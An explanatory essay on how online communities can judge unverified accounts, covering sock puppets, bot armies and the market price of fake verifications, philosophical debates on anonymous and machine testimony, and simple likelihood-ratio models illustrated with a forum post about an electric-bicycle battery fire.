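# Trusting unverified accounts: how online communities reason when identities are cheap to make

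## Accounts, people and what makes an identity cheap

Most online communities let anyone join without proving who they are. Other members see an account, which is a name with a record of posts, votes or messages. They can't see its operator, which is the person, group or program that controls it, so they have to judge by the persona, the apparent individual that the account presents. People have published under assumed names for centuries, so the problem of how far to trust such a speaker is old. It has become more pressing because a single operator can now open accounts in bulk for very little money and have software run each of them like a person.

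Suppose the owner of an electric bicycle reads a forum for that model and finds a post from an account that someone opened the same morning. The post describes a battery that caught fire while charging. There is no photograph, the writer gives no name or town, and no other member can check the story. The owner will probably wonder whether the account is real, and that runs together four questions:

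- Is the operator human?
- Does the operator run other accounts in this forum?
- Will the account still be in use next month?
- Is the operator honest, and competent to judge what happened?

### Why one answer does not settle the others

CongressEdits, an automated Twitter account that Ed Summers started in 2014, posted a notice when someone edited Wikipedia from a network address belonging to the US Congress. If a clerk had typed the same notices by hand, from the same single account and for as long, the only difference would have been that a human ran the account. Some programs even disclose that they are programs. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, describes AI agents on a platform called iLands that write to strangers offering paid work. One of them promised a journalist quick answers, "identified plainly as an agent."

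An honest person can also have more than one account. Paterson (2024), in *Sock Puppetry in Online Communication*, imagines someone who chats under one name and moderates under another. Both accounts are lasting, and closing either would not make the person more truthful. Wikipedia permits some arrangements like this and asks editors to link their accounts, unless linking would defeat the purpose of having them.

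How long an account lasts is also not a reliable sign of honesty. A person may open an account to ask one embarrassing medical question, tell the whole truth and never return. Sciencing_Bi, by contrast, was a long-lived Twitter persona whom other scientists knew as a Native American anthropologist and an active campaigner against injustice in universities. In 2020 BethAnn McLaughlin announced the anthropologist's death from COVID-19. According to Paterson, it then emerged that the anthropologist had never existed and that McLaughlin had been running the account.

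Honesty and competence are also separate qualities. Paterson gives the example of a doctor who recommends a COVID-19 treatment for money, knowing that it does not work, and a follower who passes on the same advice in good faith. Both may be human, have one account each and stay for years, but a reader should not take the advice from either of them.

Moderators often have to act before they know which of these questions they are facing. In *community forum moderation* (2026), computer etiquette relays an unverified letter from a moderator who had removed a new member's post because it seemed to be AI-written. New accounts soon appeared, all supporting the member. computer etiquette treats them as a swarm of bots, but they might have been the member's friends or one annoyed person using several names.

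Which question matters depends on the decision. A vote count is wrong if one person casts forty votes, so checking that a human controls each account isn't enough. An hour spent teaching a newcomer is mostly wasted if the account stops posting the next day. The bicycle owner wants to know about batteries, and cares whether the writer is human only insofar as that affects whether the story is true.

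### Sock puppets, alts, fakes, bots and shared names

In everyday usage, "sock puppet" covers most of these cases. Some researchers use the term for any false identity, and others for any account whose operator has at least one other account. The second definition suits automated detection, but Paterson thinks broad definitions include too much, such as accounts that people write in the voice of their cat. Paterson defines a sock puppet more narrowly, as one of several pseudonymous identities that a person uses in a particular conversation or social setting, expecting others to believe, falsely, that these identities are distinct participants.

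An alternative account, or alt, is an additional identity that its operator either openly links to the first or uses in a different setting. A fake identity misrepresents socially important facts about the person behind it, such as race or profession. Bots are automated accounts, which operators often make and control in large numbers. A collective pseudonym is the reverse of sock puppetry, since several people speak as one persona. A famous example is Bourbaki, the name under which a group of mathematicians published.

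These categories overlap because each is based on a different criterion. "Bot" refers to whether the operator is human, and "fake" to whether someone is honest about themselves. An alt becomes a sock puppet when the personas meet in front of an audience that takes them for separate people. A bot that floods a product with reviews is a sock puppet in Paterson's sense, but one that posts a joke every hour is not. None of these labels describes competence.

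Paterson's oldest example is Alexander Hamilton, who in 1795 defended a treaty with Britain in newspaper essays signed "Camillus". Two days after the second essay, Hamilton began a parallel series in the same paper as "Philo Camillus", which praised Camillus extravagantly and attacked his opponents. Camillus was a collective pseudonym, so Hamilton was using a sock puppet to applaud a group he belonged to. Monticello's *Volume III : page 428*, from a catalogue of Thomas Jefferson's library, reprints a letter according to which Hamilton, Rufus King and John Jay planned the essays together. Hamilton and King divided the writing, and Jay was to supply a conclusion but never did. A library record for Hamilton, King and Jay's *A defence of the Treaty of amity, commerce, and navigation* identifies the letter as one that John Adams wrote in January 1796. Jefferson had already named Hamilton as Camillus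 in a letter of September 1795, but the example still fits Paterson's definition, which depends on what the operator expects and not on whether anyone is fooled.

The case of Dean Browning is harder than Paterson suggests. In November 2020, a tweet beginning "I'm a black gay guy" appeared on the account of Browning, a white conservative. Paterson treats the tweet as a fake persona clumsily used as a sock puppet and calls Browning a congressman, but he was a former county commissioner who had lost a congressional primary, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A white former Pa. Republican candidate tweeted* (2020). The tweet answered a user who had replied to Browning, according to Snopes' *Did Republican Dean Browning Tweet ‘I’m a Black Gay Guy’?* (2020). Many onlookers concluded that Browning had forgotten to switch accounts, and suspected that he had meant to use one in the name of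 Dan Purdy.

Browning said that the words came from a follower's message. The Inquirer found that the Purdy account belonged to another man, William Holte, and its owner said in a video that he had sent Browning the text. If so, the account was not a sock puppet, and Browning had pasted someone else's message without quotation marks. Snopes also found the Purdy account answering other people who had replied to Browning, but a loyal supporter would do that as readily as someone running a sock puppet. The definitions are clear enough here, but onlookers could not apply them without knowing who was typing.

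Investigators had more evidence on Wikipedia. In 2015 volunteer editors of the English edition blocked 381 accounts for undisclosed paid editing and deleted 210 articles that those accounts had created, most of them promotional. Paterson classes the accounts as both sock puppets and group personas, because each participant used several accounts and most accounts were shared by several participants. The Wikimedia Foundation's statement, reproduced in *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing* (Price, 2015), is more cautious about the people involved. According to the statement, the similarity of the edits led the community to believe that one coordinated group was responsible. Similar edits are good evidence of coordination, but weaker evidence of how many people took part or who controlled which account.

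### Credence and the likelihood ratio

Readers seldom learn who is typing, so they have to work with credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the bicycle owner begins with a credence of 0.1 that the model has a battery defect, or odds of 1 to 9. The weight of the new post is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the post is if the model has the defect than if it doesn't. The owner multiplies the old odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

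Suppose the chance that some owner has a fire this month and posts about it is 0.30 if the defect exists and 0.05 if it does not. The second figure is above zero because people sometimes blame the battery for a fire that a bad socket started. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, so such a post moves the odds from 1 to 9 to 6 to 9, and the owner's credence rises to 0.4.

A manipulator is an operator who says whatever serves a goal, whether or not it is true. Suppose a rival seller is a manipulator who has a 0.20 chance of planting a post like this one, whether or not the batteries are sound. The probability that at least one such post appears is then 1 − (0.70 × 0.80) = 0.44 if there is a defect and 1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 0.24 if there is none. The ratio drops to about 1.8, and the owner's credence reaches only about 0.17, even if the post is worded identically. If the rival were certain to plant a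 post, the ratio would be 1 and the owner would learn nothing from finding one.

Readers can make this correction only if they know it is needed. Paterson (2020), in *Sincerely, Anonymous*, describes pseudonymous speech as partly anonymous because the audience can connect everything a speaker says under one name, but cannot easily connect it with the same person elsewhere. Edward Gorey's pen name "Ogdred Weary", a playful anagram, made the concealment obvious, so readers could adjust how strongly they believed what he wrote. Readers could not tell from the name "George Eliot" that anything was concealed, and the operator of a sock puppet relies on readers not noticing the concealment.

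### Three costs of an identity

How likely a manipulator is to plant a post depends partly on how much money and effort it takes to register an account, keep up a believable persona, and build a record. An operator who can do this many times over can mount a Sybil attack, which means gaining influence over a system by presenting many identities as if they were separate parties. Computer scientists have proved that a system without a central authority can almost never rule this out.

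Many platforms text a code to a phone number to try to confirm that a human is signing up. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell the means to receive these codes, so registration has a market price. A vendor can use one card for hundreds of platforms. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these vendors' prices. The underlying study, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The averages below cover the year to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's December 2025 announcement, *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

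| Country, average over platforms | Price of one verification | Platform, average over countries | Price of one verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. The Russian figure is partly out of date, because by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications registered in Russia after a new law, though they still sold those registered in other countries.

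A working account can cost more than the listed price because verification sometimes fails. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the gap came from virtual numbers, which platforms have learned to recognise and block, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. At the 21% rate, a buyer who had to pay for failed attempts would need about five per working account, costing roughly $1.24 at the average American price. That might deter a prankster with a grudge, but it probably wouldn't deter a company trying to sell something.

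Demand for these accounts also seems to rise before elections. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram accounts and 15% for WhatsApp accounts. Accounts on both apps show a phone number, which reveals a country, so an operator who wants to pass for a local has to buy an account with a local number. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram accounts.

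Language models, the AI systems that write fluent text on request, have barely changed the price of a SIM card, but they have made sign-ups easier to automate. Administrators of small communities noticed many automated sign-ups in 2026. Szell (2026) reported in August that attempted sign-ups at datasci.social, a server on the social network Mastodon, had risen by more than 1,000% in a few weeks. Szell blamed AI bots but did not give the starting number or explain how the administrators recognised the bots.

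In September, volunteers across many independent servers fought off bulk registrations. IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, warned in *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026) that the attacker quickly overcame each countermeasure. One administrator blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours with a rule that looked for the label of a common programming library. An ordinary script leaves that label, so the attack didn't require a language model. Such a script may be all an attacker needs on a server that doesn't ask for a phone number.

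The news site Digg opened a public test version on January 14, 2026 and closed it two months later. TechSpot reports that trouble with automated accounts began within hours. Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026) quotes the company on an "unprecedented" influx of AI agents and automated accounts that undermined its voting. Digg also admitted that it had failed to win a market against established rivals, so bots may not be the only reason it closed.

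Language models have made the largest difference to the work of maintaining a persona. Someone who runs five personas by hand has to write in five voices and remember what each has claimed, and Paterson notes that operators sometimes give themselves away by mixing them up. Figures for 2022 and 2023 on the website of the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index show €10 buying 10,000 fake likes but only 200 fake comments, so a comment cost fifty times as much as a like. Some of that gap was presumably the labour of writing, which a model now does for almost nothing.

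*Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (Arntz, 2026) describes promoters whose personalised replies and voice notes make it hard to tell whether they are people or programs. Researchers have formally tested how well people can make this distinction. The philosopher Jeff Sebo told Koebler that about 40 emails from iLands agents had arrived in a week, nearly all of which opened by mentioning Sebo's own research. iLands reports in *The User-Generated Agent Network* that its platform had 77,508 active agents in October 2026, and that 5,210 of them had acted on X. Many different people set up these agents, but a single operator could use the same kind of software to run five thousand personas.

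A record is harder to manufacture because building one takes time. An operator can use a model to write a year's worth of passable comments in an afternoon, but still has to wait a year for the account to be a year old. A patient operator can, however, age a thousand accounts at once in the time it takes to age one.

An operator who doesn't want to wait can buy accounts. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a security firm's survey of account sellers, describes a Chinese-language TikTok wholesaler that lists fresh accounts, accounts that have passed a real-name check and accounts with 1,000 followers as separate products. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) says that a brand can buy an old Reddit account and add upvotes at two cents each, and estimates that about 40 cents' worth of upvotes will lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. That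 estimate rests on one vendor's advertised price and leaves out the cost of the old account and the risk that Reddit removes the votes.

Because old accounts are bought and sold, an account's history is weaker evidence about its current user, even if nobody has sold that account. Three years of sensible answers about bicycle batteries are a reason to trust the person who wrote them. But if that person sold the account last week, the answers aren't evidence about whoever wrote today's post, and the forum's members usually can't tell that the account was sold.

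## How much to believe a single unverified account

An electric bicycle owner has read one post about a battery fire and cannot find out who wrote it. Philosophers use the word "testimony" for any statement in which one person tells others that something is true, whether or not it is made in court. They have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what a listener needs before accepting testimony.

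### Default trust and positive reasons

One camp, which goes back to David Hume, holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable. Those reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony, or the hearer would only be trusting one speaker on the word of another. The other camp, which goes back to Thomas Reid, holds that people may believe what they hear unless they have a defeater, meaning evidence that the statement is false or unlikely to be true.

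The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes cases for and against trusting testimony by default. In one case for it, a traveller in a new country asks the way, and a passer-by says the hotel is three blocks down the road. It seems fine for the traveller to believe this, despite knowing almost nothing about the passer-by. In another, three-year-olds learn from their parents without having checked their parents' record. Critics of default trust cite the example of a random blogger on an arbitrary website. They also cite the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's story of aliens who drop a notebook, apparently in English, reporting that tigers have eaten their friends. A reader has no evidence against the notebook, but it would be odd to believe it.

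Some philosophers take a middle position. In one version, the speaker must in fact be reliable, but the hearer needs only enough reason that relying on the speaker isn't irrational.

Whether hearers need positive reasons to believe an account or can trust it by default also affects what speakers should disclose. Matheson (2004), in *Anonymity and Testimonial Warrant*, argues that if hearers need positive reasons, a responsible speaker who wants to convince them has to give up some anonymity. A legal name matters less than where the speaker was, how they have behaved before, which groups they belong to or what proof of membership they can show. The writer of the battery post could stay nameless and still say which shop serviced the bicycle. If default trust is right, the writer has no obligation to disclose any of this.

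Matheson adds that the two camps agree once a hearer knows that speakers contradict each other, and that few interesting claims on the web go uncontradicted. Once another owner replies that the batteries are fine, the bicycle owner needs a reason to believe one account over the other. Personal details help only if someone can check them. If the poster claims to be an electrician who owns two of these bicycles, that is one more unverified statement from the same source.

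### Goldberg's argument about anonymous speakers

Goldberg (2013), in *Anonymous Assertions*, takes no side between the camps and argues that anonymity makes a claim harder to accept on either view. The argument has four premises:

1. Assertion has an epistemic norm. People should assert something only if they are well enough placed to know about it, though philosophers disagree about how well placed that is.
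2. Every competent speaker knows this, and can readily tell when someone is making an assertion.
3. Penalties, from dismissal to the loss of friends, push speakers to respect the norm.
4. Anonymity removes most of the penalties, and most of the cues that hearers use to judge a speaker.

Because both parties know the norm, anyone who asserts something presents themselves as well placed to know it. A hearer can ask "How do you know?", and a speaker who shrugged off the question would seem strange. But speakers can recognise an obligation without meeting it, so an assertion alone never justifies belief. Goldberg thinks hearers must also be alert enough that they would probably have noticed if the speaker had been lying or ignorant. They draw on what they know about the speaker, how the speaker talks, how plausible the claim is, and the setting.

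An account is easier to believe when the speaker could be penalized for lying. The pressure to tell the truth grows with the severity of the penalty and the chance of getting caught, as long as the speaker is aware of both. Newspaper readers can trust a journalist they have never met because the paper has a reputation to protect.

Readers of an anonymous claim may have little more than its plausibility to go on. The speaker knows that nobody can trace a false claim back to them, so even a scrupulous person may exaggerate more and check less. Readers can work this out, and speakers can expect them to. Goldberg concludes that readers have a general reason to doubt anonymous assertions as a class. Specific evidence can outweigh that reason. For instance, a reader who knows the subject well may see that only someone knowledgeable could have produced so plausible a claim.

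Goldberg thinks that anonymous speakers are a harder case than strangers, the usual philosophical example of extreme dependence on a speaker. Suppose a rider at a traffic light says that the battery caught fire while charging. The listener has never met the rider, but can look for scorch marks, hear the tone of voice, ask a question and recognise the rider next week. Later, the rider posts the same sentence anonymously on a forum. On Goldberg's view, the listener may have good enough grounds to believe it even if an equally well-informed forum reader does not.

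### Do the premises hold?

Most philosophers who write about assertion accept that it has an epistemic norm. Goldberg leaves open what the norm demands, but the answer affects how much a reader learns from a speaker who obeys it. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) offers a little evidence by comparing language models' judgments about what a fictional speaker called Robin may say. The judgments of the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models agreed best with a rule that Robin may assert only what she believes. In those judgments, she could assert that a skywalk was unsafe if she believed it, even when her evidence suggested otherwise. Language models learn from human writing, so this is at most indirect evidence about people. If people follow the same rule, someone who obeys it is honest but not necessarily competent. For example, a poster who blames the battery for a fire that a bad socket started obeys the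 rule if she believes what she writes.

*Anonymous testimony and epistemic responsibility*, a Rhodes University thesis, argues that norms of knowledge, truth and belief should not apply to anonymous speakers. On this view, the hearer alone is responsible for deciding whether to accept an anonymous claim, and answers for it when passing it on. Goldberg's view, that the norm stays the same and only its enforcement weakens, is more convincing, because a rival who plants a false story does something wrong whether or not anyone can trace it. But the thesis is right that people answer for the claims they pass on, since an owner who repeats the battery story under their own name can't send doubters back to the original writer.

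It's also harder to recognise an assertion online than Goldberg's second premise suggests. Boyd (2022) notes in *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces* that philosophers disagree about whether a retweet asserts anything, and that it is unclear whether a "like" can. A joke may also look like a plain report once someone has copied it out of the thread where it was obviously a joke.

The premise about penalties has a more serious problem, because people can also suffer for telling the truth. An engineer who knows of a battery defect may not report it under their own name for fear of being fired. Goldberg accepts that some speakers hide their identity for reasons like this, and the philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold has defended anonymity partly because it lets such people speak. Paterson argues that speakers who hide their identity are answerable for making their claims harder to check,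 but that anonymity is a sign of uncooperativeness only when it is freely chosen. However, a manipulator can also pretend to be an engineer who fears being fired.

Sometimes a third party can restore the pressure that anonymity removes. Goldberg describes a "security wall", a person or group that protects speakers' identities, screens what they say and takes responsibility for what gets through. Newspapers do this with confidential sources, whose names the journalist knows. A Prindle Institute column distinguishes these from truly anonymous sources, such as an unidentified caller with a tip, and says that journalists should never publish such a tip unless they can verify it independently. Goldberg's other example is Wikipedia, where anyone can easily correct an anonymous claim and readers rely on other people to catch errors. Often nobody has screened or checked a new forum post in either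 way.

Goldberg may also overstate the value of the cues that anonymity removes, such as a speaker looking nervous or avoiding the hearer's eyes. Research cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people are not very good at detecting false testimony, although other researchers disagree. If this research is right, the listener at the traffic light learns little from the rider's face, though scorch marks would still be useful.

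A better reason to trust the stranger is that spreading a lie in person takes a lot of work. A seller who wanted to do it would have to send people to traffic lights, where each could talk to one rider at a time. On a forum, the same seller can reach thousands of readers with one post. The passer-by who gives directions faces almost no penalty for lying, since the traveller will probably never see them again, but also has almost nothing to gain. Goldberg is therefore probably right that an anonymous account deserves less trust than a stranger, but the main reason may be that it is easier to deceive many people at once online.

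Boyd replies that online readers often rely on the community more than on the speaker. A baseball fan may believe a score from an unknown account because many people have liked the post and it appears near the top of the feed. If the score is wrong, the fan can reasonably blame the community that endorsed it as well as the account. But Boyd also argues, in *Trusting scientific experts in an online world*, that online readers judge information largely by how easily someone could manipulate it. Likes are easy to manipulate when accounts are easy to make, and Paterson examines how sock puppets interfere with the tools that communities use to judge credibility. Agreement among accounts is much weaker evidence if one operator controls them all, and a new post may have no likes at all.

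### A model of one account

A simple model shows how much these doubts matter. Suppose the owner asks one account whether the bicycle has a battery defect, and the account says yes. Let h be the probability that the account is sincere. A sincere account says yes with probability t if there is a defect and f if there isn't, so t and f describe its competence. With probability 1 − h, the account belongs to a manipulator who says yes in either case. The likelihood ratio of a yes is then:

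(ht + 1 − h) / (hf + 1 − h)

The table uses t = 0.8 and f = 0.2, and starts from the owner's original credence of 0.1. Its last column gives the ratio for sincere speakers who never make a mistake (t = 1 and f = 0), which reduces the formula to 1 / (1 − h).

| Probability that the account is sincere (h) | Likelihood ratio | Owner's credence after a yes | Ratio if sincere speakers never erred |
|---|---|---|---|
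| 1 | 4.0 | 0.31 | no limit |
| 0.99 | 3.9 | 0.30 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.14 | 2 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1 |

The last column shows that expertise can't make up for doubts about honesty. If the account is as likely to belong to a manipulator as to a sincere speaker, its report can at most double the odds, even if a sincere speaker would never be wrong. A long technical post might persuade the owner that the writer understands batteries, but a rival's engineer could also have written it.

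The careless speech that worries Goldberg would raise f. If anonymity makes honest people exaggerate, so that they say yes 40% of the time when there is no defect, the ratio at h = 0.9 falls from 2.9 to about 1.8. The manipulators caused a drop of about the same size.

A surprising claim should also make the owner less sure that the account is sincere. If the owner starts with a credence of h = 0.9 that the account is sincere and 0.1 that the defect exists, a sincere account would say yes only 26% of the time, while a manipulator always would. A yes should therefore lower the owner's credence that the account is sincere from 0.9 to 0.7.

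If the account answers no, the ratio is (1 − t) / (1 − f) = 0.25 however many manipulators there are, because in this model only sincere accounts say no. A statement keeps its full weight if nobody with an ulterior motive would have made it. In practice, the manufacturer might run accounts that deny the defect, and a careful manipulator might admit small faults to seem fair, so the owner has to ask who would benefit from a no before relying on this result.

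Readers rarely have data on h, so they have to estimate it from people's motives and from what those people would have to spend or risk to deceive others. The estimate should be the share of honest accounts among those making the same kind of claim, not the share in the whole forum. Most accounts that recommend a particular replacement battery may belong to sellers, even if nearly everyone who posts a photograph of a bicycle is sincere.

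People who favour default trust start with a high h, and people who demand positive reasons want evidence before they set it high. For many everyday claims the difference is small. Suppose the owner is already 90% sure that a repair shop opens at nine. A yes raises that to about 97% if the account is certainly sincere, and to about 93% if h is only 0.5. For the battery defect, the owner reaches only 31% even if the account is certainly sincere, which is too low for belief on either view. It may still be high enough to justify charging the bicycle outdoors, because that takes little effort and a fire could do serious harm.

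### Arguments that a reader can check

Some posts offer reasons that readers can examine for themselves. In *Anonymous Arguments*, Aberdein discusses a psychiatrist who blogs as Scott Alexander, and whose full name The New York Times wanted to print in a 2020 profile. The newspaper was interested in Alexander's arguments and did not plan to use the blogger as a source for uncorroborated claims. Readers could follow those arguments without knowing who Alexander was. By contrast, the value of Night Jack, an anonymous blog by a British police officer, lay mainly in the writer's inside knowledge, so anyone who doubted that a police officer wrote it had reason to doubt its stories.

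Aberdein holds that a sound deduction deserves very high credence whoever presents it, but that reasoning under uncertainty may deserve less when its author is anonymous. In 1936 the *Physical Review* sent a paper by Albert Einstein and a co-author to Howard P. Robertson, who reviewed it anonymously. Einstein called the reviewer's comments erroneous and took the paper elsewhere, but Robertson was right, and the published version had a substantially different conclusion. Anyone able to follow Robertson's objection could have seen that it was correct without knowing who made it. In the model, h stops mattering once a reader has checked an argument, because the reader's evidence is then the argument itself, not the fact that an account gave it.

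Readers can only partly check most forum arguments this way. An explanation of how a faulty charger overheats a battery may be correct physics, but it proves nothing about this bicycle unless the writer's charger was faulty, and readers have only the writer's word for that. Checking also takes time and knowledge, and a program can now write long arguments faster than anyone can check them.

Selective evidence can also mislead, even when every fact is true. Suppose 1 in 100 of these bicycles catches fire if there is a defect and 1 in 1,000 if there isn't. If somebody picked five bicycles at random and all five had burned, each would multiply the odds of a defect by ten, for a combined factor of 100,000.

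Suppose a rival searches records of 10,000 bicycles and posts links to five genuine fires. The rival would have about 100 fires to choose from if there is a defect and about 10 if there isn't, and would very probably find five either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.03, even though readers can confirm every link. Readers also need to know how many bicycles the rival searched, which the links don't show. A valid proof doesn't have this weakness, because no omitted fact can make it invalid.

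A reader who knows the writer's interests can at least guess what they might have left out. Aberdein gives the example of Nathan Smith Davis, founding editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Critics accused Davis of accepting advertisements for medicines with undisclosed ingredients. The journal printed several pseudonymous arguments in his defence, and Davis turned out to have written many of them. Readers could have judged each argument on its merits, but they would have looked harder for missing facts if they had known that Davis wrote it.

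### Whether a machine can testify

CongressEdits automatically posted notices about Wikipedia edits. Imagine a similar program that searches fire-service records and reports whether they show a battery defect in a bicycle. If it reports a defect 95% of the time when there is one and 5% of the time when there isn't, its report of a defect has a likelihood ratio of 19. If a person reports a defect only to help a rival seller, whether or not there is one, that report has a ratio of 1. The program's report is much stronger evidence, but many philosophers would deny that it is testimony.

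Sparrow and Flenady argue in *The Testimony Gap* (2025) that testimony requires a speaker who can take responsibility. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that people who assert something commit themselves to defending it and acting accordingly. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave does not grasp what the words mean. Sparrow and Flenady note that most people who have considered the matter think nobody can hold a machine morally responsible. They conclude that a machine can't assert anything, and that its output is worthless as evidence unless a human vouches for it.

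This goes too far if it means that readers can never use a machine's output by themselves. Brandom also imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as if reading a measuring instrument, even though the parrot has asserted nothing. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a person may form beliefs by watching a machine's outputs over time, but they hold that person responsible for those beliefs. So a bicycle owner who has compared the program's reports with the fire records can personally vouch for it.

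The owner still has no one to hold to account as they could a speaker. Boyd argues that people who accept testimony gain the right to blame the speaker if the claim is false and to refer challenges back to the speaker. An essay in The Conversation similarly distinguishes trust from reliance. Someone whose friend carelessly lets the tulips die may feel betrayed, but if an automatic sprinkler fails, disappointment is the most that makes sense. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) says that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for their conversational partners, and treats this as a form of respect. A lying human has the standing to testify but does not show that respect. The rights Boyd describes are also of little practical use against a liar nobody can identify.

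Some dispute that testimony needs a responsible speaker. Boyd points out that if the rights come from the norms governing an act of testimony, an instrument could in principle testify. Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that people in many domains already treat AI outputs as testimony by judging them true or false, challenging them and citing them as sources. But people also check and cite thermometers, so these habits don't settle whether there is a speaker. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that responsibility for a chatbot's words seems to belong to the chatbot itself, and concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

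Language models can write text that reads like a witness's report. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model trained on text inherits traces of people's testimony without gaining the standing of a witness. The paper predicts that training will preserve general patterns of wording more consistently than information about who said something and where it came from. A model may therefore write a convincing description of a battery fire that nobody saw.

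A person controls the fire-record program and can change it, which matters more for the bicycle owner's credence than whether philosophers count the program as a testifier. An operator could run an accurate service for a year and then make it report a defect that the records don't show. If there is a 10% chance the operator has done this, the likelihood ratio of a "yes" answer falls from 19 to about 6.6.

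## Can anyone tell whether an account is a person?

The bicycle owner may also wonder whether a person wrote the post about the battery fire. A human author would rule out the easiest way to plant the post, which is to have software write it. Forum members look for clues in an account's writing style, age, past posts and photographs. A clue is evidence of a person only if people show it more often than programs do.

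Suppose 60% of people make a typing mistake in a short post and only 10% of automated accounts do. A mistake then has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of a human writer. If operators learn this and make their software mistype, so that 90% of automated accounts make mistakes, the ratio falls to about 0.67. A mistake is then weak evidence of a program, even though people type as they did before. Operators will do this whenever the benefit of passing for human outweighs the effort.

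### Costly signals and conventional ones

Donath's *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* uses ideas from biology to explain how people judged each other in the 1990s on Usenet, a network of text discussion groups. An assessment signal is hard to produce without the quality it advertises. A stag has to be strong and healthy to carry big horns, so a rival can judge its strength by looking at them. A conventional signal is linked to a quality only by custom. Anyone can buy a T-shirt that says "Powerlifter", and if enough weak people wear one, the shirt is no longer evidence of strength.

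People keep using conventional signals because they are easy for everyone to use. An employer reads a CV before spending an afternoon on an interview, even though it is easier to lie in a CV. Punishing liars can keep such signals fairly reliable, but somebody has to check for lies, and Donath points out that this has its own risks when the suspect is honest. Someone who challenges the man in the T-shirt to a fight could get hurt if the man really does lift weights.

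An assessment signal can also turn into a conventional one. On early Usenet, software added the sender's account name to the top of each message, and changing it took considerable skill, so the name was good evidence of where a message came from. Later programs let writers enter any name and address, so readers lost most of their reason to believe this information, even though the top of a message looked the same as before.

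### How fakes weaken the real thing

The philosopher Don Fallis makes a related argument about video in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). Deepfakes are realistic videos that people make with machine learning, often showing someone saying or doing something they never did. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains that viewers trusted video partly because faking it took a lot of time and money. Once faking is easy, a video of a politician taking a bribe may well appear even if there was no bribe, so even a genuine video carries less information than it used to.

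Fallis compares deepfakes to king snakes, some of which are harmless but have the same coloured rings as the venomous coral snake. If every coral snake has rings and so does 1 in 100 of the harmless snakes nearby, the likelihood ratio in favour of venom is 100. If 1 in 4 of the harmless snakes has them, the ratio is 4. In *Real Fakes*, Harris (2022) applies the same reasoning to "fake people", meaning bots and humans who post under invented identities. Harris adds that a fake does damage only if it convinces its audience, and a snake expert, for example, can still tell the two species apart.

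To judge whether an account is a person, a forum reader needs to know how common automated accounts are, as well as how closely they resemble people. Predators face a similar problem with harmless snakes that have rings like those of venomous coral snakes. UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001) describes a field study in which attacks on ringed snakes increased as coral snakes became rarer, to the north and at higher altitudes. Where coral snakes are rare, the rings may be just as good an imitation, but any given snake is less likely to be venomous.

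Harris concludes that readers' suspicion should depend on how likely their environment is to contain fakes. That likelihood depends on motive as well as on how easy fakes are to make, so a post recommending a replacement battery, which a seller has a reason to fake, deserves more suspicion than most. If only existing fakes mattered, members of a forum without bots would have no reason for doubt, even if a seller had a thousand bots ready to post tomorrow. But if the mere ability to fake something were enough to justify doubt, nobody could learn anything from testimony, because people have always been able to lie.

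Habgood-Coote (2023) argues in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* that deepfakes are much less worrying once we recognise how far trust in recordings depends on social norms, and that there are precedents in photographic manipulation. Such norms might also protect a small, close-knit forum, but anonymity weakens them.

### Style, age, history, photographs and puzzles

Writing style used to be hard to fake. Donath quotes a mailing list's warning to newcomers about a notorious member, who could be recognised by a few favourite words whatever name appeared on the message. Language models have made imitation much easier, perhaps even of particular people. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from ten years of one author's messages. Twenty of the author's friends and colleagues judged who was who in a text chat. When the system competed with a friend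 who was also imitating the author, judges picked the system in 7 rounds out of 10. Against the real author, it lost 13 rounds out of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance in so small a study. The players also had to discuss a set topic so that they couldn't ask about shared memories, as real friends could.

Account age fails as a sign that an account is a person for another reason, which is that a program can wait a year at least as easily as a person can. Building a posting history takes more than waiting. Donath describes Owen Koslov, who answered several questions a day about aquariums in a dry, authoritative voice, and regular readers came to know how far to rely on him. A language model can now write such answers, so a history like his is still evidence of competence but only weak evidence of who or what is typing.

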